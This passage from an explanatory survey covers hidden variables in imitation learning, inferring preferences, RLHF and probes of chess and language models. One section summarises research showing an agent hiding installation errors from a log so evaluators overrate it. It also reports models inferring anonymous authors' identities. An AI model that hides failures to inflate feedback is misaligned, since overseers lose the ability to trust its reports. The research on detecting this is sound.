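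The model can predict these records as well as any model could. It gives a probability of 1/2 that she will buy, and it predicts a profit whatever she does. When she buys, the profit forecast is right because her purchase shows that the price is about to rise.

Now the model trades by sampling from its own forecast of the expert's next action. It buys half the time and still forecasts a profit with certainty. But its purchases are unrelated to the price, so it makes a profit only half the time. More records of the expert would not help, since the model already predicts them perfectly.

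Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors auto-suggestive delusions and trace them to the difference between observing and intervening. Let θ be what the expert knows, a the action and o the outcome. The two forecasts are

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

The first formula is correct for an action the expert took, and the second for an action the model generated. In the second, do(a) means that somebody set the action from outside. The formulas differ only in the probability of θ. In the trader example, the probability of a coming rise is 1 if the trader bought and 1/2 if the model generated the purchase.

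The same thing happens if the office replaces the clerk with the predictor and lets it decide each invoice by sampling from its forecast. If it rejects a new vendor's first invoice, its probability of rejecting the next one rises from 0.26 to 0.65, just as if the clerk had rejected the first. The predictor now acts like the second clerk described earlier, who went by the vendor's log, so its logs have the same distribution as the old ones. About 20% of vendors still end up with nine in ten of their invoices rejected, but this is due to chance rather than warnings. A probe on the predictor's activations would find strong evidence of warnings even though nobody sent any.

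### Why an imitator can fail to learn from its mistakes

Ortega and colleagues tested whether bad results correct the error, using a simulated gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator has an exact model of the machine and the expert, but does not know which arm is best.

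Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3, which is not the best arm, and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by six (0.6/0.1), and the lack of a payout divides them by three (0.25/0.75). The odds double, so the imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 each time arm 3 fails to pay out. If it treats the pull as its own intervention, it updates only on the payout, and the odds fall to a third of their previous value.

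In three sample runs of twenty rounds, the imitator that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. The imitator that treated them as interventions explored more and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar test over 2,000 rounds, with many error rates for the expert and the feedback. At some rates, the imitator that treated its own pulls as the expert's chose an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right one time in five. Slightly different rates could make it succeed. The odds calculation suggests why, since success depends on whether the feedback outweighs the false evidence from the pulls. The calculation also fits their finding that the imitator coped with noisier feedback when the expert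 made more mistakes, because an unreliable expert's actions are weaker evidence. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the greater overlap between what the expert and the imitator do.

Engineers had already seen this tendency to repeat the last action in driving systems, where it affected steering, braking and acceleration. Swamy and colleagues prove that an imitator that trains on the results of its own actions can eventually match the expert's average performance, provided that the hidden context stays fixed, the history eventually reveals it, and early mistakes are recoverable. If the context changes at every step and leaves a trace only once, the history does not help.

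Language models also condition on their own output. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who the author is, so the model continues as if the name were correct and repeats the mistake in the rest of its answer. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small if the rest of the context is informative about the hidden variable, and large if it is ambiguous.

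### When copying an expert works

Only some private observations cause trouble. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drones that film motorway traffic. The footage shows the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights, which drivers also use. In a toy version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always responds correctly and earns a reward of 1. An imitator that takes each action exactly as often as the driver does, for every recorded position and speed, earns 0.5.

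They prove a condition for when imitation is possible, given only a diagram of which variables affect which. The imitator must observe some set of variables that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. The tail light violates this condition because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is safe. If it affected only the driver's action, copying would work. In the clerk's office, a predictor could replace the clerk without loss if the warnings were idle gossip, but not if they identified dishonest vendors.

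*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the condition to sequences of actions. For each action, either the condition must hold or the action must make no difference to the outcome once the later actions are fixed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert can see from those hidden from the expert too. An imitator can use the history to learn about the variables that the expert sees. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) treats whatever the expert sees and the imitator doesn't as an additional confounder.

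### Why retraining on its own actions corrects the model

When the model acts without access to θ, its actions are independent of θ, so P(θ | a) equals P(θ) in the records of those actions. The formulas for observing and intervening then give the same answer. If the model trades and then retrains on its own trades and their real results, it learns that a purchase leads to a profit half the time. The model doesn't need access to θ for this, but the real outcomes must be available, and θ must vary independently of what the model does.

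Douglas and colleagues tested this with Decision Transformers, models that learn from records of play and then generate moves after a token that specifies the desired result. In their padlock game, the model has to set 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, but the last five change. The model trained on games by experts who knew the whole code, so every switch they flipped ended up in the right position.

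When the model played, it set the ten predictable switches correctly, guessed the rest, and was far too confident that the lock would open. The KL divergence between its forecast and the correct one was 1.386. After the model retrained on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, the divergence fell to 0.177, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining improved the model's forecasts of its own results but gave it no information about the last five digits. The expert records were still very useful, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in just 0.05% of games.

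A related problem arises when the hidden cause is how the agent will play later. Suppose a player picks three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though a diamond is the better opening. Players in its data who started with a diamond usually lost by playing a heart later, but the model itself would follow a diamond with two more.

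Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful games leads to optimal play in the limit. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. The games they studied are small, and they leave tests on full-scale language models to future work. They point out that the training that turns language models into assistants also uses the models' own outputs, so it may already reduce both problems.

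Records of what experts did are not enough for this correction. If the model buys where the expert sold, the record does not show what would have happened next. A record that starts with a purchase can't fill the gap, because the trader may have known something different on that occasion. Ortega and colleagues propose asking an expert who knows θ what she would do at each point the model reaches, and training the model on her answers. They also warn that if a model's text enters its later training data as though people had written it, retraining will confirm the delusions. The model's own text can't correct them because it contains neither the real results nor the expert's answers.

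### One pattern of choices, several pairs of belief and aim

Suppose a clerk always rejects invoices from vendor A and approves those from vendor B. The clerk values rejecting an invoice at 0 and approves it if the expected value of paying it is positive. At least three kinds of clerk would behave like this.

| Clerk | Believed chance of fraud | Value of paying a fraudulent invoice | Value of paying a genuine invoice | Expected value of paying |
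|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | A 60%, B 10% | −1 | +1 | A −0.2, B +0.8 |
| Strict | A 20%, B 2% | −10 | +1 | A −1.2, B +0.8 |
| Accomplice | A 10%, B 60% | +1 | −1 | A −0.8, B +0.2 |

The balanced clerk thinks A is probably dishonest. The strict clerk is very afraid of fraud, though he thinks A is probably honest. The accomplice wants fraudulent invoices to go through and thinks they come from B. These differences would matter to an employer.

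Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples of the same ambiguity. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects.

People in strategic settings may also have reasons to hide their aims. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder dislikes accepting unfair offers (those below 40%) by an amount F, and expects a future gain of I from rejecting them, through a reputation for toughness. The responder accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds F + I, so someone watching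 repeated games can learn only the sum. The responder accepts anything above 0.2 whether F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 or the other way round.

The difference matters if both players know that they will never meet again and that nobody is watching, because then only F counts. The responder accepts offers above 0.05 if the motive is mainly reputation, and above 0.15 otherwise. A proposer who is at least 90% sure that the motive is mainly reputation does best to offer just over 0.05. The expected payoff is at least about 0.855, compared with about 0.85 for a safe offer just over 0.15. If the proposer is wrong, both players get nothing. The proposer could not have corrected this mistake by watching more earlier games.

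Data from changed conditions can resolve some of these ambiguities. If the employer convinces the clerk that an invoice from A is genuine, the balanced and strict clerks approve it but the accomplice rejects it. If the employer convinces the clerk that a new vendor has a 20% chance of fraud, the balanced clerk approves and the strict one rejects. These tests work because the employer sets the clerk's belief, provided that the clerk chooses what serves the clerk's own aims.

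### Preferences when rationality is unknown

A fourth clerk shares the balanced clerk's beliefs and the accomplice's aims, but always chooses the option that is worse by those aims. Paying A has an expected value of +0.2 for this clerk, so the clerk rejects it, and paying B has an expected value of −0.8, so the clerk approves it. This clerk decides exactly as the balanced clerk would with the same beliefs, however the employer changes them.

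In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, bias and error. The person's policy π is what that person would do in every possible situation, and any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is an explanation of it.

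For every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always output that policy. Even an observer who knows a person's complete policy therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, under some of these reward functions it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

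The obvious reply is that a planner that ignores its input is absurd, and that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. They consider three degenerate explanations:

- The person wants nothing and simply follows π.
- The person is perfectly rational, and values each action that π prescribes for its own sake.
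- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and disvalues each of those actions.

Any explanation of the person contains enough information to compute π, and a few more lines of code turn π into each of these three pairs. The three pairs are therefore about as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish the balanced clerk from the fourth one.

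They also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each human bias is and when it applies. This is a conjecture with qualitative support, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the results hold only for languages that can briefly express the few operations involved.

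Since all these explanations agree on every action in every situation, even a perfect predictor has no reason to represent one rather than another.

### Replies that add assumptions or data

People can judge one another's aims, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible aim or a mistake, and they hope a small set would be enough.

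The most common assumption in practice is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but sometimes make random mistakes. It fails when errors are systematic. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and finishes it on the last possible day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes all her behavior to random noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs), never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

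The second model does better because its designers already suspected procrastination. Other biases would require other assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone cannot confirm that the assumptions are right. Another option is to collect records of the same people over a long period, which show whether someone is carrying out a plan. Steinhardt and Evans note that such records are rarer than brief observations of many people, and that the long records held by internet companies mostly omit what people do offline.

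### Good predictions from the wrong hidden variables

A model can predict well even when its hidden variables are systematically wrong. This can happen when the model is misspecified, which Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, defines as having no setting of its parameters that matches the true distribution. If some setting does match, the model is well-specified, and under some technical conditions, fitting it to enough data recovers the right parameters and the right probabilities for its hidden variables.

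Steinhardt points out that a variable labelled "the utility function" may not represent what people value. The example is a model of which drinks people buy, with a hidden variable for how much each person values each drink. People prefer cold drinks on hot days, but the data don't include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the preference to something correlated with hot weather, such as the month. It may also assign more uncertainty to what people value, or make the values of different drinks more similar so that random choice explains the rest. Each of these changes improves the fit but gives a wrong answer about what people want.

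A model can lose very little accuracy by getting someone's preferences wrong. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A model that represents her goal could be right every day, but a small mistake about how the work serves the goal might bring it below 99%. Selecting models by accuracy would then favour the one that is completely wrong about her aims. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a true account of someone's goals should also improve the detailed predictions. They reply that models of underlying structure have predicted less accurately than simpler ones before. For a long time, language models that used only recent words predicted text better than models based on grammatical trees.

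Steinhardt proposes judging hidden variables by whether they give good predictions under many changed conditions, not just on data like the training data. To pass, a model must correctly represent any aspect of a preference that would affect behaviour under one of those conditions. He calls this an end goal rather than a training method, because we usually don't observe what would have happened under other conditions.

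A large neural network's flexibility may reduce the risk of misspecification, but it makes the other problem worse, because a network that can represent every planner and reward function can represent all of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations. An overseer using such a network may be unable to determine from the data which explanation is right, but using a more rigid model of people risks a confident wrong answer.

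### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and the model is then trained to produce the kind they prefer. Their comparisons also have hidden causes, including what each evaluator believes the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of a situation.

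In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation produces an error in the log unless the agent has used a command that hides errors. If the log has no entry for the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, not trying is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −6. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a missing entry means a hidden failure values the outcome at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding a failure raises its apparent value from −5 to −0.6, although it lowers the true value from −5 to −6.

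Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns how good the agent's behaviour appears to them and trains the agent to maximise that. Lang and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than the truly best policy partly because evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value so that evaluators underestimate it less. For example, it might produce a long log that nobody wants to show that an installation worked.

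The proof uses the fact that a policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. If RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate smaller. The theorem assumes that what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened. It also assumes that evaluators choose according to expected value, with some random noise, which is generous to them.

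The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly what policy the agent followed and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but then they would hardly need to look at the log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example from real training, in which evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball.

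### Recovering values by modelling what evaluators believe

If we knew what the evaluator believed, we could apply the feedback to the behaviour they believed occurred instead of the actual behaviour. Approval of the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping balls. Lang and colleagues consider the case of unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. They prove that the feedback then determines the value of each course of events, up to a constant, except for changes that cancel out in all the evaluator's expectations. They call what remains undetermined the ambiguity.

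The empty log is ambiguous in this way. The feedback gives only the weighted average of the values of a hidden failure and not trying, 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. It would be the same if a hidden failure were worth +3 and not trying were worth −1. A system that learned these values would hide failures on purpose, even with a correct model of the evaluator. The ambiguity can be smaller in larger problems, because the value of a course of events is the sum of the values of its steps, and many courses of events share steps.

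In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used the evaluator's true beliefs found it in three. That version failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicts an ambiguity there too. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

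People rarely have beliefs about every step of what an AI system did, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. Suppose an evaluator's rating of a piece of code is the sum of the values she gives to the features she thinks are present. She values working code at +2 and a security vulnerability at −5. One piece works but contains a vulnerability that she doesn't notice, so she rates it +2. If she notices no vulnerabilities in any of the samples, her ratings would be the same whether she valued vulnerabilities at −5, 0 or +5. An analyst who knew from other samples that she values working code at +2, but wrongly assumed that she had noticed the vulnerability in this one, would conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

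If the evaluator also rates a similar piece of code −3 after noticing its vulnerability, the difference between the two ratings gives the value of a vulnerability, −5. The analyst can then correct the value of the first piece from +2 to −3, even though the evaluator still misjudges it. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that actually occurs is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they see. Evaluators can still misjudge particular cases, provided the analyst knows how they are wrong.

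That knowledge is hard to get, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument it can't be inferred from the ratings alone. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A model that covers the true one is enough, as long as the covering model leaves no ambiguity. Covering means that it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building the covering model from the internal features of a large AI model, in the hope that human concepts are weighted sums of those features. No experiments have tested this proposal so far. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a very broad model may need much more varied feedback.

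### Hidden context and spurious factors in preference data

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values, but real preference data come from many people, and the learning algorithm may have no information about what distinguishes them. Suppose beginners tend to ask simple questions and prefer long answers, while experts tend to ask difficult questions and prefer short ones. Expertise then confounds the ratings, because it affects both the question and the preferred length. A model trained on these ratings may learn to answer simple questions at length, even when the person asking is an expert who prefers short answers.

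Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar showed in experiments how to control such confounding, but they gave the algorithm each user's objectives, which real data sets seldom record. They recommend collecting data that helps to infer those objectives, and making targeted interventions instead of relying on whatever users happen to ask. For example, one could ask beginners and experts to rate answers to the same randomly chosen questions, so that the type of question no longer depends on who is rating.

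Preference data also contain spurious factors, such as length or flattery, that influence ratings but don't represent what people would want on reflection. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that if the analyst can measure a stand-in for the spurious factors, such as the length of the answer, the hidden factors independent of that stand-in are identifiable as a block. The stand-in needs only two values, but the distribution of the spurious factors must differ sufficiently between them. They then train the reward model, which scores answers, on that block alone.

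"Spurious" has a purely statistical meaning in this theorem. Thorough answers are usually longer, so thoroughness is statistically dependent on length and falls outside the block, even if people value it for good reasons. The analyst still has to decide which associations are undesirable, and this requires a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

If no stand-in is available, Ng and colleagues use differences between raters. Given enough varied raters, each of whose ratings is a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise, the factors that all the raters share can be identified as a block. For example, if one rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the right ones only if every rater responds to all the factors that matter and no spurious factor influences every rater. If all the raters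 prefer a confident tone, the method will treat confidence as part of what people want, and if some overlook security vulnerabilities, it will leave security out. Adding raters with the same bias or blind spot would not change either result.

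## What trained models of chess players and writers encode

Chess is a good place to check whether a trained predictor tracks hidden causes, because ratings measure players' skill and chess engines measure the quality of their moves. Accurate prediction also requires tracking skill, because it varies between players, shows in their past moves, and affects their future moves in ways that the position does not determine. Writing is harder to study because there is no comparable measure of what an author believes.

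### A network that never saw a rating

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in a list of moves, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or player ratings. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares.

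The moves in a chess game fully determine the position, so a network can compute it exactly. But the moves are only evidence of a player's skill, because a weak player can have a good game. The clerk's decisions are likewise only evidence of a warning.

Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Even the second probe did fairly well because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen therefore switched to a clearer test, separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger trained network and 69.3% on a randomised network of the same size.

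Random weights scramble the moves without erasing them, so a probe can detect some signs of skill even in an untrained network. Training clearly made skill easier to decode, reducing the probe's error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%. However, the test excludes everyone rated between 1550 and 2050, which is most of the players, and the probe would presumably do much worse at distinguishing a player rated 1700 from one rated 1900.

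### Adding and subtracting skill

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations during play should make the network predict a stronger player's moves, and subtracting it should make the network predict a weaker player's. Each version played 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win.

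| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop in the last column is weak evidence by itself, since almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, but Karvonen kept the changes small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal. The improvements are stronger evidence because damage rarely makes a network play better. They were small from the standard starting position, perhaps because the average training game was already at a higher level than the network could reach.

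Twenty random opening moves look like the work of terrible players, so a network that predicts what such players do next should play terribly too. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low skill, which supports this explanation. But no weak player had made those moves, so the network made the same kind of mistake as the imitator at the gambling machine, which treated its own pulls as evidence of what an expert knew. Adding the skill vector partly corrected the mistake.

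Skill, or something close to it, can therefore be decoded from these networks, and the networks use it. The vector may contain more than skill, because a difference between averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of games, such as the kinds of position that strong and weak players reach.

### What past moves add to a rating

A model that receives the players' ratings can still learn more about the players from the game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts the move a human played with 57.1% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2. In a smaller version of Maia-3, adding the previous seven positions to the input raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Extending the input to the previous 31 positions gave no further gain.

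The best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few details such as castling rights, so earlier positions would be almost useless for predicting a perfect player. Monroe and colleagues suggest that they help predict human moves because people form plans and reveal weaknesses. The gain in accuracy was largest at low ratings, which fits this explanation. But part of the gain may come from information about castling rights, because the model's input shows only where the pieces stand, and earlier positions can reveal whether a player may still castle.

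Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie that predicts how long a player will think and when the player will resign, as well as the player's moves.

### What a simulated novice overlooks

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input, so skill is not hidden from it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses Maia-2 to study whether a network that predicts a novice's blunder still represents what the novice overlooked. The equivalent in the clerk's office would be a predictor that detects a forged invoice and forecasts that a trainee will approve it, in which case an overseer would want to know about the forgery.

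Maia-2 processes the board with a convolutional encoder and then two transformer blocks. The rating changes what the transformer blocks attend to. A final linear layer, the same for all ratings, turns the result into a score for each move. The researchers varied only the rating, which has 11 levels, from "below 1100" to "2000 and above".

They collected 1.15 million positions in which the model's top prediction is a blunder at the lowest rating, then changes to the engine's best move at some higher rating and remains that move at all ratings above it. A blunder here is a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points relative to the best move. They then labelled the positions with 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can compute from the board, such as whether a knight forks two more valuable pieces or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. In 93.6%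 of the positions, the move predicted at the low rating failed to deal with at least one of these concepts that the move predicted at the high rating did deal with.

Probes for the concepts did no worse at low ratings than at high ones, which suggests that the network doesn't simulate novices by representing less about the board. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest without retraining.

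The architecture explains at least some of this stability. The rating has no effect until the encoder has processed the board, and each transformer block adds to a running vector without replacing it. Any concept the encoder has computed is therefore present at every rating unless a later block cancels it. The probes show that the concepts are available, but the architecture already made that likely.

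### Getting the better move out

Jiao and colleagues therefore tested whether they could turn the low-rating activations into good moves. They retrained only the network's final layer to output the best move, training a separate version for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

In a second test, they left the final layer unchanged and steered the activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best detected each concept, then amplified those features. As a control, they amplified random features in the same way. The table gives the share of positions in which each version chose the best move.

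| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 14.4% is low partly because the researchers chose only positions that the model gets wrong at the lowest rating, but the recovery is still strikingly large.

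The best moves used to train the new final layer can't fully explain its performance, because a linear layer can only reweight what the frozen activations contain. Even when the researchers trained it only on activations from the highest rating, it still chose the best move in 80.0% of cases in the lowest band. The activations for a simulated novice must therefore contain much the same information about the best move as those for a simulated expert, in much the same format.

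In the steering test, amplifying the concept features changed the predicted move far more than amplifying random ones, while the accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point on average. The features can therefore influence the move even when the model is simulating a novice. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how the network uses what it represents about the board, though they don't claim this is the only mechanism.

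But both interventions also gave the network information about which concept mattered, because the researchers kept only positions in which the best move deals with the target concept and the novice's move doesn't. A final layer trained on positions with a threatened queen could learn to save the queen every time, and it would do well on test positions chosen the same way. A human novice would probably also play better after hearing that the queen was in danger. When the researchers applied the new layers to positions selected for other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest. The experiment shows that someone who knows which concept matters can recover the better move, but an overseer often won't know which concept matters.

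### Why the network keeps what the novice misses

Predicting novices may require some of this information too. Suppose 20% of novices notice a threat to their queen, and all of them move it. The other 80% move the queen 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. The probability of a queen move is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 with the threat and 0.05 without it. A predictor of novices has to distinguish these positions, even though a queen move may not be its top prediction in either. If no novice noticed such threats, both probabilities would be 0.05, and a model trained only on novices could ignore the threats.

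The same Maia-2 network predicts both weak players, who miss threats, and strong players, who respond to them. The experiment therefore can't show which of these tasks leads the network to represent threats. The original Maia could be used to test this, since it consists of nine separate networks, each trained on players from one rating range. If a network trained only on weak players also represented the threats they miss, that would be much stronger evidence that predicting people's mistakes requires representing what they overlook.

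There is also no record of what the human players saw. A novice who loses a queen may have missed the threat, or may have noticed it and chosen a bad reply. The 172 concepts cover only the current position, not plans several moves deep. Jiao and colleagues stress that their results don't show that language models work the same way. If language models do, one that imitates a poorly informed evaluator might still contain facts the evaluator missed.

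### Guessing who wrote a text

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described a test of Claude Opus 4.7 in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She pasted in 125 words from an unpublished draft of a political column, and the model named her as the most likely author. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), a friend got the same answer on another computer, and Piper got it again through the API, which carried no information about her. The model also identified her from a film review, a piece of fiction and a college application essay.

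Piper acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, that she has published a great deal and that the start of a political column narrows down who the author could be. Stevens has a much smaller public profile but got a similar result, described in *Claude knows who you are*. These are individual stories, and people whom the model failed to recognise have less reason to write about it. Still, they show that a language model can sometimes infer an author's identity from a short text and report it.

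A wrong answer is harder to interpret. *SAE Truesight* points out that prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model has inferred, since the model may fail to put it into words. Researchers have therefore also looked inside the network for authors' and users' attributes.

### Probes for a chatbot's picture of its user

In an early study, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found linear directions in several open-weight chatbots that corresponded to inferences about the user. Members of the group had published probes in 2024 that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

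*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares those scores with what a simple classifier could learn from only the words of the conversations. The classifier reached 92% to 98%, so the probes added little or nothing. A language model produced the conversations by playing users with given attributes, and the role-play was designed to reveal those attributes. Garg concludes that the scores do not settle whether the chatbot represents its user.

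In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but between 0.39 and 0.43 when they had to recover what the same models inferred from natural conversations. A probe that does well on prompts with explicit cues may therefore be detecting the cues rather than what the model has inferred about the user.

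Their alternative begins by asking a model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and trust in AI. They then train one linear map to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to insert those numbers into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Both maps are trained to make the copy give the same answers as the original. If the copy succeeds, the 128 numbers must contain what the model inferred about the user.

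Probes on these numbers recovered the model's inferences from natural conversations with scores of 0.66 to 0.68. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the numbers to target one attribute flipped 78% of answers about it, compared with 21% for edits to the raw activations and 13% for random edits. But the targeted edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether different models represent users similarly. They rotated and rescaled one model's representations to match another's, then inserted them into the second model. When the two models disagreed about the user, the second adopted the first's answer 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. The representations match only partially, as one would expect from models that do not make identical predictions.

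All these scores measure agreement with the model's own answers, not with the facts about the user, and a model's picture of a user can be stable but wrong. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gave a model written profiles of 1,500 users and tested whether a linear probe on its activations could identify the dominant genre in each user's actual review history. The probe was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing romance would have been right 53.0% of the time. The activations formed neat clusters, but these followed the wording of the profiles, not the users' tastes, so an overseer who labelled them "romance fans" or "crime fans" would have been misled.

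### Inferences that change the answer

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use what they infer about a user. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair included hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, but neither stated the attribute. Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

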